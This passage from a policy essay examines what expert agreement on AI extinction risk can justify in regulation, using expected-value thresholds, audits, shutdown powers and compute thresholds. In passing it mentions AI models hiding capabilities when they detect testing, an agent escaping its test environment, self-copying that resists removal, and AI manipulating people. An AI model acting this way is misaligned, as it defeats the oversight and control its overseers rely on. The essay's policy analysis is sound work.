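If a panel publishes dissent, journalists may give two dissenters as much space as ten colleagues. Members who speak early can still sway the rest. Miller cites some studies in which discussion made groups more extreme and others in which it brought them closer to the truth. A panel could guard against the harmful effects of discussion by privately recording each member's view beforehand and afterwards, and publishing both sets of answers.

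The UN panel states in a disclaimer that no member has to endorse every point, but it doesn't state which points members rejected, how many did so or why. Readers therefore can't tell whether all 40 members or only most of them supported the sentence about the lack of reliable control methods. In the thematic briefs it plans to publish between annual reports, the panel could state how many members supported each of its most important findings.

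## What expert agreement can settle about the content and scope of regulation

Even if a panel reported exactly how many experts accepted each claim about AI risk, a legislature would still have to decide what to require and of whom. Anyone who argues from expert agreement to a particular law relies on four premises:

1. Nearly all relevant experts agree that the risk of human extinction from AI is not negligible.
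2. Lawmakers should defer to those experts on that point.
3. A risk of that size warrants government action.
4. The proposed law would reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.

The first premise is mostly factual, and surveys can test it. They support only a weaker version, that a large majority of AI researchers see at least a 1% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. Whether a risk is "negligible" is also partly a value judgement, because people differ on how small a chance of everyone dying has to be before they would ignore it.

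The second premise combines a question about competence with one about democracy. A lawmaker can accept that AI researchers know more about AI than she does and still think that voters are entitled to reasons they can understand. She can also defer to researchers on the danger without deferring to them on the remedy.

The third premise is about values, and AI researchers have no special authority over it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They would have wanted a figure about a thousand times lower to be optimistic. A researcher's expertise could help Khan judge whether 15% was a reasonable estimate, but not whether a risk of that size was grounds for optimism.

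Assessing the fourth premise requires the widest range of experts. Machine-learning engineers can judge whether a test detects a dangerous capability, but economists are better placed to estimate what a delay would cost, and lawyers are better placed to say whether a court would uphold the rule. How much cost is acceptable is again a question of values. A campaigner who says that a bill must pass because AI experts agree is usually relying on their authority for claims outside their field.

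### When a rule is worth its cost

A simple calculation connects the last two premises. Suppose that AI has a probability *p* of causing extinction, and that extinction would be a loss of *L*. A rule costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk. It then prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, and on expected value it is worth having if that exceeds its cost:

p > C / (r × L)

A rule that removes a tenth of the risk (*r* = 0.1) and costs 1% of the loss from extinction has an expected benefit greater than its cost only if *p* exceeds 10%. If the rule costs 0.01% of that loss, *p* has to exceed only 0.1%.

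People who disagree about the risk can still agree on the cheap rule, which is justified if the risk is above 0.1%. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The expensive rule, which is justified only if the risk is above 10%, would divide AI researchers roughly in half, because the median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey was 10%.

Economists have used more detailed versions of this calculation. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that US government agencies typically assign to a life. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. His main scenario has a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove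 a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year on reducing the risk, even if nobody cares about future generations.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with other assumptions. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. The approximation he uses to explain these cases implies that spending in the main scenario is worthwhile only if the ten-year risk exceeds about 0.33%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% covers the period to 2100, so their ten-year estimate would probably be below that threshold. Whether a large public programme makes sense could therefore depend on whether one uses the experts' or the superforecasters' estimate, though the choice hardly matters for a cheap rule.

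*The Economics of p(doom)* addresses a more drastic choice, whether to develop AI that would raise economic growth to 30% a year. In its main scenario, society should go ahead only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. Most AI researchers' estimates are higher, though many of those researchers want faster progress. But Jones mentions his earlier work, in which people should accept fairly large risks if AI also makes them live longer. Economists who share a method can still disagree about halting AI development, because the answer depends on how they value growth and longer lives.

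### What the calculation leaves out

There is no agreed dollar value for the loss from human extinction. The judge Richard Posner put it at $600 trillion, as recounted in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the world. Posner valued each life at $50,000, based on what people will pay to avoid very small risks of death. That came to $300 trillion for everyone alive, which he doubled to allow for future lives. But workers tend to value their own lives at around $5 million, a hundred times as much. At Posner's valuation, a rule that costs $60 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile if the chance of extinction exceeds 0.1%. At $5 million a life, the same rule is worthwhile if the chance exceeds 0.001%.

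Some people treat the loss as infinite because extinction would prevent every future life. The threshold then falls to zero, and any rule that reduces the risk at all is worth any finite cost. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. They point out that people don't set priorities this way. For example, governments spend little on stopping asteroids, although a large one could wipe out humanity. This is a good reason to reject infinite values, but not a reason for governments to ignore a 1% or 10% risk, which is far from tiny.

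Nobody knows how much a given rule would reduce the risk, either. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a policy that would cap the monthly chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI and delay development by no more than 12 months. In the main scenario, safety researchers using all of a company's computing power would need at least 17.2 months to make the final model safe enough. The policy allows them at most 30 months, the 18 that development would take at full speed plus the 12 of delay. Both limits can therefore hold only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 ÷ 30). Nobody has measured its productivity, and the scenario relies on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

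In Gan's model, a slowdown could also backfire. Building a stronger AI system carries some risk, and so does each month that people use an existing one. If companies develop the same systems more slowly but do no extra safety research, the risk from building them stays the same and the risk from using them grows.

A rule can add risk in other ways, for instance by moving work to a less careful country. If it adds a probability *a* of extinction, the condition becomes:

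p > (C / L + a) / r

The cheap rule above was justified only if the risk of extinction, *p*, was more than 0.1%. If the rule also adds a tenth of a percentage point of risk, *p* has to exceed 1.1%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions make extinction more likely, that would count against even a restriction that cost nothing.

Experts also disagree about whether regulation hinders innovation. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a survey of experts on European AI policy. Of the panel, 46% thought the EU's approach was unlikely to hinder innovation, 19% thought it was likely to, and the rest were neutral.

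### Regulating while experts disagree

The legal scholar Matthew Tokson argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that lawmakers need not wait for a reliable probability of catastrophe before regulating AI. He notes that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without exact figures. He recommends "maximin", choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. If doing nothing could end in extinction, and the worst result of a safety law is slower growth, a lawmaker following maximin would pass the law.

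But few laws would make extinction impossible. If humanity could still die out under a law, the worst outcome is the same with or without it, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. A legislator who prefers the law has to believe that it makes extinction less likely, so the choice still depends on probabilities. Tokson also overstates the agreement somewhat when he says that a majority of AI experts see at least a 10% risk. In the survey available when he wrote, the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question. He is right that uncertainty alone is no reason to do nothing, and he accepts that a rule's costs could still outweigh its benefits.

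Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would do more good than harm even if the extinction risk were negligible, so these policies are worth having whatever *p* is. In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) suggest several candidates, including independent audits, incident tracking, disclosure and clear liability for damage. A public register of incidents, for example, could record both a biased benefits system and an AI agent that escaped from its test environment.

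This approach avoids most of the disagreement, but a government that adopts only what everyone can support may do far too little if the worried experts are right. If the risk is 10% and its policies remove a tenth of it, humanity still faces a 9% chance of extinction. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised this concern, asking whether policies shouldn't also be good enough if the risk is *high*.

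A precautionary approach requires those who promote a technology to show that it is safe, rather than requiring the government to prove that it is dangerous. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports by US states, presents this approach as an alternative to managing harms after people have adopted a technology. The state reports hardly considered slowing AI down or refusing to use it.

Shifting the burden of proof determines what happens when evidence is missing, but not how much evidence is enough. It can also ignore the dangers of delay, such as deaths from a disease that AI could have helped to cure. One answer is to require precautions only when the probability of harm passes some threshold, and then only precautions with minor downsides. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) criticises a principle of this kind for AI systems that might be able to suffer,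 because nobody can say with confidence whether a given system passes the threshold. The same problem arises with extinction, although fewer experts would disagree about a low threshold such as 0.1% than about one of 10%. A principle that requires only precautions with minor downsides also can't justify a halt.

Lawmakers can write a rule that takes effect only when AI systems show a particular ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments" of this kind in companies' own safety policies. For example, a developer commits to add security measures and monitor a model's use if the model could meaningfully help novices make and use biological weapons.

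Such rules let people agree on a response even when their forecasts differ. Suppose Nadia expects AI systems to be able to copy themselves to other computers and resist removal within two years, while Peter thinks this is fifty years away. Both could support a law that forbids releasing any model with that ability. Nadia thinks the law is urgent, and Peter thinks it will impose almost no burden because it won't apply in his lifetime.

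Experts might still disagree about whether a model has a given ability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) warns that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether a system has crossed it, can block action. In 2025 several developers said they could not rule out that their models had crossed a threshold, so a law has to specify what happens when tests are inconclusive. Models can also often detect when they are being tested, and might hide what they can do.

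Companies can also rewrite their voluntary commitments. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, some observers thought it had weakened several promises. No outside body could demand a justification, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). A legislature could fix this by putting the trigger and the response into law.

### What each rule needs experts to agree on

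| Rule | What experts need to agree on | Importance of the exact extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies hold useful safety information that they can share without helping attackers | Low |
| Audits | Which tests are valid, and who is independent enough to run them | Low |
| Shutdown powers | People can lose control of AI systems, and a shutdown would work in time | Moderate |
| Halt | The risk is large, a halt would reduce it, and rivals would stop too | High |

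Disclosure is the form of regulation that needs the least agreement among experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which shaped California's SB 53, recommended disclosure while noting that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use, so publishing it is a small burden. Publication doesn't make a model safer by itself, but it may help settle disputes among experts, so their disagreement about the risk is partly a reason for disclosure.

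Experts come closest to a consensus on audits. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), 50 of 51 respondents agreed that companies developing artificial general intelligence should have outsiders audit their models. About 78% supported registering large training runs in advance, and 73% supported notifying a government body before release. The sample was small. The survey also concerned good practice by companies, so a respondent could favour audits without wanting a law to require them.

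Experts can broadly support audits in principle and still disagree about what auditors should do. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 safety measures. Some said that audits alone may not catch complex or long-term dangers, and several cautioned that the value of a risk assessment depends heavily on who conducts it. Arnold and Toner suggest that the US government start by requiring independent certification for some of the AI systems it buys. That would give auditors a chance to develop their methods before a law made every frontier company depend on them.

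One kind of shutdown rule requires a company to be *able* to turn off its systems. Justifying it requires experts to agree that people can lose control of AI, as the Hugging Face break-in suggests. Engineers also have to find out whether a shutdown would still work after a system had copied itself elsewhere.

Regulation may also allow an official to order a shutdown. The main question is then how to weigh false alarms against missed warnings. Suppose that turning off a system by mistake would cost $1 billion, because hospitals and banks rely on it, and that failing to turn it off in a real emergency would cost $1 trillion. The official should then order a shutdown whenever the chance of a real emergency exceeds about 0.1%. Experts can estimate that chance from the specific incident, without agreeing on how likely AI is to eventually cause extinction. But elected politicians should decide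 how many false alarms the country will tolerate.

Justifying a halt to frontier AI development requires expert agreement on nearly everything that bears on its benefits and drawbacks. The drawbacks would be enormous, so it matters whether the risk of extinction is 0.1% or 10%. The benefits depend on what safety researchers achieve during the halt and on whether rival countries also stop. Only about a third of AI researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey wanted even a slower global pace.

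Experts would also have to agree on when a halt should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying experts in the United States and China about the risks and the best ways to address them. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority at first, but expects opinions to converge as the dangers become more apparent. This prediction is a guess, but governments that agree on a halt without agreeing on what would end it might abandon it at the first political opportunity or keep it long after the danger has passed.

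A legislature could decide that even a 1% risk of extinction is intolerable, and so avoid arguing about whether it is really 10%. It would still need evidence that a halt would make extinction less likely. AI researchers' agreement that the risk is not negligible provides no such evidence.

### Whom a rule should cover

Extinction risk gives a government no reason to regulate a hospital program that sorts appointment letters, however high *p* is, because regulating it would not reduce that risk. It is difficult to separate such systems from dangerous ones before anyone knows for certain which are which. Bommasani and colleagues compare four kinds of test for doing this.

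| Test | Example | When the answer is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company size | Employees or revenue | Before training | Misses small companies with powerful models |
| Cost of development | Computing operations or money | Roughly, before training | A poor guide to how dangerous a model is |
| Capability | Score on a test of hacking skill | After development | Experts dispute which tests to trust |
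| Reach | Number of users | After release | Too late for dangers during development |

Company size is a poor way to decide which companies AI regulation should cover, because some leading developers have few employees, while a large bank that is only trying out AI has many. The Kill Switch Act's revenue requirement has a similar flaw.

Most existing rules are based on the number of computing operations used in training. Developers can estimate this number in advance, and data centre owners can help check it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this lets regulators examine a model before it causes harm. But developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated.

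Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it compute for longer during inference, which is when someone uses it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold places a duty on inference. A company could therefore keep a model's training just below the legal threshold and then make the model more capable than a regulated rival by running it for longer.

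AI researchers have reached no consensus on whether regulation should use computing thresholds. Bommasani finds that some support them if governments design them well, some would avoid them as poor measures of risk, and some would use them only alongside better measures. A workable compromise is to use computing power as an easy first screen, then test the models it picks out for dangerous capabilities. Both the California report and *Beyond Training* accept this limited role for computing power.

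Someone other than the regulated company should decide whether a rule applies to it. New York City requires employers to audit hiring software for bias, but lets them decide whether the law covers their software, and few have complied. The EU instead lets a scientific panel alert regulators to dangerous models that fall below its computing threshold. This is a sensible use of experts, because legislators have already decided what the law is for and the panel only has to judge particular models.

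A law whose scope is set for extinction risk will miss many present harms. A program that unfairly rejects women's job applications uses a tiny fraction of the computing power of a frontier model. Richards and colleagues argue that rules for superintelligence may work badly for other problems. For example, restricting the open release of models might keep them from dangerous users, but it could also strengthen monopolies and make it harder for outsiders to examine them.

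They also claim that concentrating on extinction could weaken efforts against known harms, while concentrating on known harms would not weaken efforts against extinction. The second claim is doubtful. Some work helps with both, such as research on how AI systems manipulate people, but a bias audit of hiring software does not help keep an AI agent inside its test environment. Parliamentary time spent on either problem is also unavailable for the other. Governments could avoid part of the conflict by applying similar duties with different tests for who must meet them. Those responsible for sufficiently capable systems would have to guard against loss of control, and those responsible for widely used systems would have to check for discrimination.

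### What the public should decide

The strongest argument for letting the public decide is that everyone's life is at stake. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 2% risk of death, but the patient decides whether to have it. Nobody can individually refuse the risk from AI, because a person who never uses it would still die in an AI catastrophe. Citizens therefore have to make the choice together, through representatives they can vote out. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the principle that a state must justify its restrictions. This principle matters most when a rule burdens some people much more than others, as a ban on openly released models would.

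They use this principle to argue against restrictions, but it also counts against the companies. If the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that AI is dangerous, it is hard to see why a company should be allowed to endanger everyone because of a controversial belief that AI is safe. Tokson objects that, taken seriously, the principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws, since reasonable people dispute the basis of most of them.

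People who would rather leave decisions to experts can point to seat belts. The United States required them in new cars from 1968, but a 1984 Washington Post poll found that 65% of Americans still opposed laws making people wear them. Seat belts have since saved thousands of American lives a year. A legislature that had waited for majority support would have let many people die. Voters also have little reason to study AI safety tests, and they rarely reward politicians for preventing a disaster. An independent agency can act early and keep working on the problem between elections.

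The comparison with seat belts has limits, because engineers could count deaths in cars with and without them, and nobody can do the same for extinction. AI experts deserve the most deference on claims they can check, such as whether a shutdown mechanism works, and less on how much danger is acceptable.

A legislature could set the acceptable level of risk itself and leave experts to judge whether a company stays within it. The FRONTIER Act would instead let outside assessors weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risks, so they would be making a judgment about values as well as facts. Congress could avoid this by writing a maximum risk into the law, although assessors would struggle to measure whether a model exceeds it.

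Voters would need help to understand such a limit, because many people who could accept a 1% risk each month would be appalled to learn that it can mean a one-in-five risk over a year. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a 1% monthly cap on each company's existential risk. Gan calculates that a hazard of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year. With two companies at the limit, the chance of catastrophe over the year would be about 21%.

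The public can also check what experts say. From the 1960s to the 1980s, oil companies' research predicted global warming fairly accurately, while the companies told the public that the science was uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from this history that outsiders should verify what AI companies say about risk. Disclosure lets them do so and gives voters a better reason to trust experts than credentials alone.

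Rules that impose more on people need more public consent. A requirement to publish safety tests affects a few companies, and a legislature can reasonably adopt it on expert advice even if most voters aren't following the issue. A halt to AI development could put people out of work, delay medical treatments and affect national security, so experts who want one should have to persuade the public as well as legislators.

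Public pressure can distort what experts said, for example by turning a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment into a 10% chance that everyone dies. Such mistakes do little harm if they lead to a rule that imposes little burden, because the rule would be worth having even if the risk were much lower. They matter much more if they lead to a halt to AI development, which might be justified at a 10% risk but not at 1%.
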